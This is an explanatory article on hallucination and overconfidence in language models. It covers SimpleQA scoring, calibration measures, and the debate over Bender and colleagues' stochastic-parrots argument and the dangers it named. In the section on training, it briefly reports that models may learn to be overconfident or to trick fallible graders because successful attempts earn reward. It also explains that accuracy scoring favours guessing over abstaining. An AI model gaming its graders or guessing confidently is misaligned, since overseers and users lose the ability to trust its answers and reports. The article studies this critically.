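# Hallucination and overconfidence in generative models: causes, scoring and the stochastic-parrots critique

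## What hallucination, overconfidence and calibration mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, following patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Most of their output reads well and much of it is true, but some is false or unsupported and reads just as well. Researchers call this hallucination. A related fault is overconfidence, where a model gives its answers more confidence than its accuracy warrants, or answers when it would have been better to say "I don't know".

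The most common way of scoring models can hide both faults. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's small models and SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so declining a question scores the same zero as answering it wrongly. o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini's, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and got 46% of the ones it answered right, while o4-mini got 24% of the ones it answered right.

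The figures first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and performance document released with the model, and neither model could search the web. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They got 20.6% correct and 76.8% wrong for o4-mini, and 16.0% and 20.8% for the newer model. These results differed from the earlier ones by a few points but showed the same pattern. Both models are now old, and OpenAI noted even in 2025 that some models came close to 100% on SimpleQA. The comparison is still useful for understanding scoring, but it doesn't show how often current models err.

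A SimpleQA score is also no guide to everyday error rates in 2025, because the benchmark includes only questions that models had already got wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had paid trainers write questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer answered each question independently, and the team kept only those where the two agreed. At least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, also had to be wrong. After a third trainer checked 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagree. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An error counts as incorrect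 even if it is hedged, as when a response names the right footballer but adds that a second man may have scored too.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition fits SimpleQA, where every question has one right answer and the model has no document to work from, but it fits other tasks less well.

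*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word back to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a document, the word came to cover factual errors too. The last two definitions can conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true, but it is a hallucination under the summarisation definition because it contradicts the passage.

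*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes the two standards as faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied source, and factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. Hallucinations are also classed as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and this definition is fairly stable, but the meaning of "extrinsic" has shifted. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), it covers output that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), it covers output that contradicts the training data or reality. Two papers that both report measuring "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore have measured different things.

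In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with a model's input or its training data, whether or not it is factually correct. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, although Paris has since hosted the 2024 games. They do not count this wrong answer as a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. The distinction has some merit, because the remedy for stale knowledge is newer information, while the remedy for invention is declining to answer. But it is hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data include Wikipedia.

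Liu and colleagues more modestly propose that anyone who measures hallucination should say what they are treating as the truth. Their scheme has three parts: a reference that settles what is true, a statement of how much of that reference the model has access to, and a rule for which source to trust when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference. For example, a news story might report that a company missed its revenue forecast, while a summary of the story gives the revenue correctly but says the company beat the forecast. The story is the reference, the model has access to all of it, and no outside source can override it. The claim about the forecast is false, so the whole summary counts as a hallucination.

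This scheme has a separate class, "unknown", for claims that the reference cannot settle, so it leaves out much of what worries people in practice, such as confident details that nobody can trace to a source. For most purposes, it is better to define a hallucination more broadly, as a plausible statement by a model that is false or that has no support in the model's input or in anything the model could know. SimpleQA can detect only the false ones. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and correctly guesses the date, a 1 in 365 chance, the grader marks the answer correct.

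Some people dislike the word "hallucination" because a language model does not perceive anything and so cannot misperceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, ask for a more precise metaphor. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that in medicine, confabulation means producing false memories to fill a gap, without intending to deceive. That is closer to what happens when a model supplies a missing date. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The term excludes errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained a common misconception, since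 those have a different cause.

Other critics, including philosophers, prefer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that the same process produces both true and false output. Because the word applies equally to a model's true statements, it cannot be used to count errors, whether or not it describes the models well. "Hallucination" has remained the standard term.

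### Fluency, support and usefulness

Fluency is how natural and well-formed a text reads, whether or not it is true. A statement has support when a supplied source or established fact backs it. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together in human writing. For example, someone who can write a detailed, well-organised treatment plan has usually studied medicine.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. Another gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and the third named Carnegie Mellon and 2002. Each answer looks like a real dissertation record, but none has the right title or year. *Black Box Warning*, an article for infectious-disease doctors, describes a more dangerous error. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, produced a structured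 plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan recommended starting antiretroviral drugs at once, which a randomised trial had found to increase deaths in such patients. A non-specialist would have found little in the wording to suggest the plan was wrong.

Writers on this subject often call a supported statement "grounded", which can be confusing because the word has two meanings. In engineering papers, a grounded answer is one that a document supports. In philosophy and linguistics, grounding is the link between words and the things outside language that they stand for, such as between "coffee" and the drink. A program could copy every figure correctly from a company's accounts, and so be fully supported, without settling whether its words had any such link to money or goods. It is clearer to call an answer backed by a document "supported"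 and keep "grounding" for the link between words and things.

Support is closer than fluency to what a user needs, but it is not the same as usefulness. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. If software that summarises a medical consultation wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect.

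A score tracks usefulness when higher-scoring answers serve the person better. Kalai and colleagues write that the score *s(c, r)* of a response *r* to a question *c* should approximate the response's utility, *u(c, r)*. Utility varies with the setting, and they contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy doesn't preserve this ranking, because it gives zero to both a wrong answer and no answer.

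One simple fix is the net score, which is correct answers minus wrong answers, with abstentions counting zero. Abstention means declining to answer, saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. On OpenAI's 2025 figures, o4-mini gets −51 points and GPT-5-thinking-mini gets −4, which reverses their ranking. Both models also do worse than a program that declined every question, which would get 0. The net score assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good, which is plainly false for an elevator limit.

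### Calibration and overconfidence

Whether an answer is worth giving depends on how likely it is to be right, so it matters whether a model's confidence indicates that likelihood. Calibration is the match between confidence and results. In the statistician Philip Dawid's standard example, it should rain on about 30% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 80 will be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident by 10.

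Two measures each summarize this as a single number. Expected calibration error groups answers by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here all 100 answers have 80% confidence, so they form one group and the error is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The 60 right answers contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the 40 wrong ones (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 each, which averages to 0.28. If the model had given every answer 50% confidence, it would have scored 0.25.

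Expected calibration error and the Brier score measure different things. If the model had attached 60% confidence to all 100 answers, its expected calibration error would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which 40 were wrong. Its Brier score would still be 0.24, because that score falls to zero only if the model attaches 100% to the right answers and 0% to the wrong ones.

Neither number measures how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this for calibration error with a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. It has no calibration error, but it hallucinates every time. Calibration error can also be at its maximum without any hallucinations, if a model is always right but always reports 0% confidence.

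Wei and colleagues measured models' confidence in two ways on SimpleQA. First they asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Stated confidence rose with accuracy, but every model was consistently overconfident. Then they put each question to a model 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as the measure of confidence. By that measure, the confidence of o1-preview, the best calibrated model they tested, roughly matched its accuracy.

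Ordinary users see only a model's wording, which may not reflect how uncertain the model is. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the attempts shows that the model had no settled answer, but a user who asked once would see only a bare date, which implies certainty. Overconfidence therefore has to include answering when declining would have scored better, even if the model gives no percentage.

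### How developers train and choose models

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false; the model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the language as a whole. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant using example answers, ratings or automatic rewards. Preference training, for example, rewards answers that people rate higher, or that a second model trained to imitate their ratings scores higher. Other rewards go to answers that an automatic check marks as correct.

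Developers try to reduce hallucination during post-training, but this stage can also add to the problem. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete because tools were disabled or images were missing, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

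During both stages, developers test candidate models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers then use the scores to guide almost every decision, including the choice of data, model design, training method and which model to release. Most of the prominent benchmarks they reviewed score by accuracy, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Under this scoring, a technique that halves a model's wrong answers but lowers its accuracy by two points counts as making the model worse.

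How strongly benchmark scores influence developers is a matter of judgement, because Kalai and colleagues examined the scoring rules and did not observe developers making decisions. Their own example is mixed evidence, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini even though the newer model's SimpleQA accuracy was two points lower.

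## The stochastic-parrots argument: fluent text without meaning

In 2020 and 2021, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a few researchers argued that rising benchmark scores had led their field to mistake fluent text for understanding. They said a language model learns which words go together but not what the words mean, and called such a model a "stochastic parrot". Something stochastic is random in any single case but follows definite probabilities over many cases. *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives the example of starting hands in poker.

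If the argument is right, a model produces true statements and hallucinations by the same process, and fluent wording is no evidence that a statement is supported. But the argument combines a claim about what counts as meaning with a prediction about what text-trained models could never do, and the prediction has held up much worse.

### Where the argument came from

The argument grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018 about whether a system could learn meaning from text alone. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, then set out their side in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, their paper won a prize at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *On the Dangers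 of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the parrot phrase a year later. Much of that paper concerns other dangers of large models, such as energy use, biased training data and misuse.

Two of its four authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"), led Google's AI ethics team. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and she left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research. Google fired Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its code of conduct. *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's page of press coverage, includes several reports on the dispute from December 2020, three months before the paper came out. The phrase "stochastic parrots" later spread far beyond computer science, and Bender, Costello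 and colleagues discuss its influence on public debate and education.

### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as the link between a form and something outside language. They write this as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to get across. Each pair (*e*, *i*) in M joins an expression to an intent that it can evoke, and understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a listener to do something to a real window, and a listener who works this out has understood. The intent can also concern something abstract, such as a bank account, a computer's file system or an imaginary world.

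An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. A listener combines that meaning with knowledge of the situation and with guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." Dictionaries don't define "China trips" as people who have recently been to China, but someone planning a dinner would understand the phrase at once.

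With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language pairs forms with meanings.
2. A language model learns only by predicting strings of text, so its training data contain form and nothing else.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to show which meanings go with which forms.
4. The model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.
5. Readers still find meaning in its output, because they are used to text that somebody wrote for a reason.

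Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place.

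O handles small talk well because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. O cannot connect "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it sends something B often said in similar exchanges: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if she lived long enough.

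Bender and Koller use the story to make two claims. The first is that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because it has never had any link between the word and the thing. The second is that O's replies would eventually give it away. Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Good enough replies would refute the second claim but not the first, however many there were.

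Bender and Koller support the argument with research on children. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and English-learning infants can pick up Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. They conclude that nobody should expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. This is the weakest part of their case, because the research shows how children learn, and a network that learns from billions of sentences may not need the same help.

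### How readers supply the coherence

People talking to each other keep track of what the other person knows, believes and wants. In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues argue that we do the same with text from strangers, using a partial picture of the writer to interpret the words. We cannot easily stop doing this when a program produced the text. They describe the coherence we find in such text as "in the eye of the beholder" because we supply part of it ourselves.

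"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", using probabilities drawn from its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

Bender and colleagues illustrate seemingly coherent text with an answer from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. GPT-3 named Dmitry Utkin and added a birth year, a seat in the Russian parliament since 2016 and several military commands. Utkin never sat in parliament, so the answer is also a good example of hallucination. GPT-3 stated the false claim in the same style as the correct name.

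The argument does not explain how often such errors occur. A system with no access to meaning might still be right 99% of the time, if true sentences are common in its training data and easy to continue. Bender and Koller also warn against confusing communicative intent with truth, since a speaker who intends to communicate something can be mistaken or lying. Whether a model has access to meaning therefore does not determine whether it is reliable. The argument does give a reason not to infer from a text's fluency that its claims are supported, and later experiments test how far readers make that inference.

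### Passing tests without understanding

In 2021, supporters of large models could point to the models' results on tests of language understanding. The fifth section of the parrots paper, "Down the garden path", argues that models can pass such tests by using spurious cues, which are patterns in the questions that happen to go with the right answers.

The evidence came from experiments on BERT, a Google model from 2018. In one test, a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two statements connects them. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct choices. When they added a negated copy of each item with the right answer reversed, these words no longer favoured either choice, and BERT's score fell to about chance.

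Tom McCoy and colleagues examined a test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that BERT was relying on shared words, so they wrote pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". BERT did significantly worse than chance on these pairs.

Bender and colleagues saw two risks in this. Researchers may believe machines understand more than they do, and they may spend years improving scores while neglecting other approaches. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They wanted researchers to work harder at finding out how models get their answers, and suggested evaluating a system's worst performance as well as its average and its best.

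The experiments are convincing about BERT and those two tests. They don't support the paper's much broader claim that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in any system of this kind. A model that exploits a cue in one test may solve another properly, and a later model may not need the cue. The lasting lesson is that a high score is weak evidence of an ability until someone has removed the shortcuts from the test. Even then, scoring by accuracy would reward guessing, the separate fault that Kalai and colleagues found.

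"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether the effort spent on large models brought the field any closer to general language systems. This worry about research strategy looks mistaken in hindsight, because later models from the same line of work can translate, summarise, write software and answer questions on almost any subject.

### Does the definition settle the matter in advance?

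Gyges's *Polly Wants a Better Argument* is the most thorough attack on the stochastic-parrots argument. Gyges calls the argument's definition of meaning circular: if meaning requires something outside language, and the training data are only language, the conclusion follows trivially and no observation could count against it.

This is partly right, because the definition makes meaning a relation to something that text doesn't contain. But the claim that nobody could *infer* that relation from text goes further than the definition. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before they had seen it. Whether text carries enough information about the world for a similar inference is an open question that no definition can answer. Bender and Koller's third step is therefore a substantive claim, and evidence can count against it.

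Gyges has a better case against how Bender and Koller treat possible counterexamples. They discuss translation systems that learn from separate text in two languages, with no translated pairs. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A critic could reasonably ask what performance would change their minds.

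There are other theories of meaning. On a distributional view, a word's meaning comes at least partly from the words that appear around it, and a model learns exactly those patterns. On a functional view, meaning depends on the role an expression plays in reasoning and action. Bender and Koller respond to one such view, that "meaning is use", by arguing that use involves real people pursuing real purposes and is more than a pattern in text. Gyges notes that people learn about group theory and *habeas corpus* almost entirely through language. Bender and Koller could reply that a law student already speaks a language whose everyday words connect to things. Neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to a model's output, because they disagree about what the output would have to show.

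Gyges's objection to the octopus thought experiment is less successful, because Bender and Koller stipulate that the octopus, O, is hyper-intelligent and can listen for as long as it likes. Gyges says that a real octopus would fail because it is not clever enough and would hear too few messages, but that something much smarter with access to every message ever sent would probably come to understand. Bender and Koller claim that no amount of listening would be enough, so the real disagreement is over whether text contains enough information for understanding.

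### What a model can learn from form alone

Bender and Koller make their claim more precise using Java, a programming language. They imagine a model that trains on all the working Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They say the model would fail if asked to execute a program, because the code by itself does not include information on how to execute it.

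Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). Othello players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flipping their opponent's discs. The team trained a small GPT-type network to predict the next move from earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong on about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

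A probe might find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the encoded board affected the network's predictions. They altered the internal activity to flip a disc on that board, and the predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The lists of moves evidently contained enough information for the network to reconstruct the game. Bender and Koller can't dismiss this result on the grounds that the board is abstract, since their definition of meaning covers abstract worlds such as file systems.

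The result has limits. Othello is a tiny game with exact rules, unlike the world people write about, and the researchers supplied the labels for the probes. The network tracked something with the structure of an Othello board, but nothing in its training connected that structure to discs on a table.

Gyges relies on an experiment with ordinary language from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as similar. For example, if a vision model places two pictures close together, a language model might place their captions close together too. More capable language models agreed more closely with the vision models. Gyges takes this as proof that text-only models converge on "a shared model of the world". However, the agreement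 reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot or a little.

Bender and Koller had already accepted that models learn "some reflection of meaning", including which words are similar. The two experiments suggest that this reflection is richer than they expected. Text contains a lot of information about how things relate to each other, and a network can use it, but text still doesn't show which physical object the word "coconut" refers to.

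### Images, code and rewards

Current chatbots learn from more than text. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings, and they say so. A model that also receives what they call grounding data, such as photographs paired with text, could learn meaning to the extent that those data represent communicative intent. They call this kind of research exciting. Gyges is therefore wrong to say that they wrote as though text-only models were the entire frontier of the field.

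They also discuss unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right output for a given input. Java code on GitHub often includes them. They write that a learner that could identify and interpret the tests would have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

Gyges uses this concession to argue that major models since GPT-4 have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own standard. These models have learned from images, and post-training rewards them for code that runs, proofs that a checker accepts and answers that people rate highly. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly argues that "stochastic parrots" described models trained only to predict the next word, and that today's models, which are trained further, are nothing like them.

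This objection succeeds against applying the 2020 argument unchanged to a current chatbot. But Gyges goes too far in treating every reward as the same kind of grounding. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and a unit test gives direct information about that function. A person's rating of an answer about history shows that the person liked the answer. If the rater didn't check the date of a battle, the rating carries no information about that date. A model can therefore learn well what code does without becoming any more reliable about obscure biographies.

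Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, gives the parrots paper a sympathetic line-by-line reading. He finds the hardest of its claims to accept is that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind", because a whole industry uses post-training to adjust models to suit an imagined reader. He also sees an easy objection to its statement that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", since much of the web consists of people doing just that. He answers that the data preserve the form of those exchanges but not the intentions behind them.

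Salvaggio also considers a model that looks up a train timetable. He writes that the lookup makes the model more useful, but that the train's position still reaches it as text. Even if the timetable adds no grounding, it gives the model's answer the support a passenger needs.

### Catapults, sums and proofs

Bender and Koller made some concrete predictions that have since been tested on later models. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the opening "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. None gave the right answer; the answers included seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only from predicting text.

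That was wrong, and the evidence appeared before their conference. In May 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. At that point, GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text. When its prompt included some solved examples, it got all 2,000 two-digit additions right, and about 80% of three-digit ones. Memory can't explain this, because the team found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. Bender and Koller had argued that without meaning, a system like O would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, but GPT-3 had learned something more general.

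They also tried GPT-2 on the bear attack, and one continuation advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They said the advice was poor because GPT-2 didn't know what the words meant, so they clearly regarded useful advice as relevant evidence. Gyges replies that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. Gyges also cites a test in which an early GPT-4 worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its plan began with the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid.

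The catapult comparison is not quite fair, since A's catapult was a new invention and the web contains many instructions for ordinary ones. The egg problem is closer to what O faced, but it is a single example from a paper promoting GPT-4's abilities. Still, Bender and Koller said that the amount of text makes no difference, so they can't attribute these successes to the amount of text the models had. Their expectation that practical problems would reveal such systems' lack of understanding has not held up.

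The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence of ability. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. In November, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation, and both proofs came with Lean versions. Accidental cues in a problem's wording cannot make Lean accept a false proof, and the training data could not have contained a proof that nobody had found. "Haphazardly stitching together" is therefore a poor description of how these proofs were produced.

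The proofs do not settle whether form alone is enough for meaning, because models now also learn from rewards for correct answers. They also do not test the link between words and physical things, since mathematicians define their objects in words and symbols. They show little about how often the same models hallucinate, because Lean rejects false steps in a proof but no comparable program checks facts such as a stranger's birthday.

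### Bender's position in 2026

Bender still defends the argument. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she retold the octopus story and added that "the meaning is not in the text". In one of her examples, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and B says yes. A concludes that B recommends the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." The words are the same on either interpretation, but what B has committed to and what A may reasonably conclude depend on the two people and their situation.

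In May 2026, Bender answered her critics in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She wrote that the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis, and that multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, have understanding only in a thin sense. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objects to broad uses of the phrase, arguing that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, so "AI is a stochastic parrot" does not describe any single thing. Mitchell has also said that the phrase applies to language models, not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them.

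If "stochastic parrot" only describes how a program learned, no exam result can refute it. But then it also gives no grounds for predicting what the program will fail to do, which is how many people use it. The 2020 paper did make such predictions. A description can also be inaccurate. "Trained to predict text" is true of every language model's pretraining, but "haphazardly" is hard to reconcile with a network that keeps track of an Othello board. Granting multimodal models even a thin understanding is also a concession, though one to be expected from the 2020 paper's remarks on photographs.

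The original claim is correct if read narrowly. A model trained only to predict text has no direct link between the word "coconut" and coconuts, and no message of its own to convey, so it lacks meaning as Bender and Koller define it. The claim is false in its popular form, which says that language models only recombine what they have read and so cannot solve new problems. How far the narrow claim applies to current chatbots depends on the subject, because their training gives them much more contact with the behaviour of code than with the facts of most people's lives.

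The point about readers doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. People treat fluent text as the work of someone who knows the subject, and this would be risky even if models understood every word. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, think ordinary language increases this risk, and they object to saying that a chatbot "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes". "Makes up" does suggest a speaker with a purpose. But users still need a word for false output, and we can define hallucination by whether the output is true and supported, without assuming such a speaker.

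The parrots paper also gives a practical test for communicative intent in a footnote, asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Salvaggio's version of the phrase likewise includes operating "without accountability". Making models more capable doesn't change who is accountable, though laws and contracts could. If an organisation agreed to answer for its chatbot's statements, readers could hold it responsible for a false one, whether or not the chatbot understood it.

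## The dangers the stochastic-parrots paper named, and what has happened since

Bender and colleagues devoted most of the 2021 stochastic-parrots paper to the dangers of building ever larger models from ever larger collections of web text. Few of their warnings depend on whether a model understands anything. For example, powering a model emits the same carbon whether or not it understands text. The warnings can therefore be right even if the popular form of the parrot claim is wrong, and most of them were at least partly right.

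| Warning in 2021 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Energy use and cost will keep rising | Borne out, although the paper's best-known figure was far too high |
| Datasets will be too large to document | Borne out, and company secrecy has made it worse |
| People will be able to extract private data from models | Borne out |
| Models will reproduce bias and may amplify it | Borne out for reproduction, unclear for amplification |
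| Web text will favour dominant views | Partly borne out |
| Cheap text will serve propaganda and extremist recruitment | Borne out for propaganda, not shown for recruitment |
| Synthetic text will enter later training sets | Borne out, with milder effects so far than many feared |
| Retraining will cost too much to keep up with social change | Not borne out |

### A mistranslated greeting

One of the paper's examples of a fluent error comes from machine translation. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. The Hebrew was fluent, so anyone who read only that version had no reason to suspect a mistake.

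Bender and colleagues argue that better fluency makes such errors harder to catch, because a smooth translation lacks the garbled wording that would alert readers to a problem. They expected large models to make this worse by keeping long passages coherent, which would remove cues that might otherwise reveal an error.

The arrest happened in 2017, before the large models the paper is about, so it isn't evidence that those models cause more errors of this kind. A newer system might well have translated the greeting correctly. The case still shows how much harm one fluent error can do when the reader cannot see the source and acts without checking.

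### Energy and money

Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to consider environmental impact first. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of CO₂, when the average person was responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The procedure was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a network and keeps the best. Google had used it to improve the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

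The estimate was about 88 times too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) calculated a figure of 3.2 tonnes from the hardware and data centre that Google had actually used. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-sized models, but Google's researchers had run it on a small substitute task and scaled up only the designs it found. The rest of the difference came from Google's efficient chips and buildings.

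An architecture search also differs from training a model, because developers run the search once and can then reuse the design many times. Training the standard large Transformer once, on ordinary hardware in an average US data centre, emitted about 0.14 tonnes.

Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google, which had just fallen out with Gebru over the parrots paper. They had an interest in a low energy estimate, but they also had measurements that nobody else had. Strubell and colleagues had to guess at details that Google had not made clear, so the correction supports the parrots paper's argument that developers should report their energy use.

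The trend in training emissions was as bad as Bender and colleagues feared. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost twice the mistaken figure of 284 tonnes cited in the parrots paper. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 before that paper came out. Estimates for later models are much higher.

| Model | Estimated training emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
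|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 552 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5,184 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,930 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 72,816 or about 150,000 |

The GPT-4 and Llama figures are from the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, as Outlook Business reported in *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American*. The lower figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) equates that figure with driving 17,000 cars for a year.

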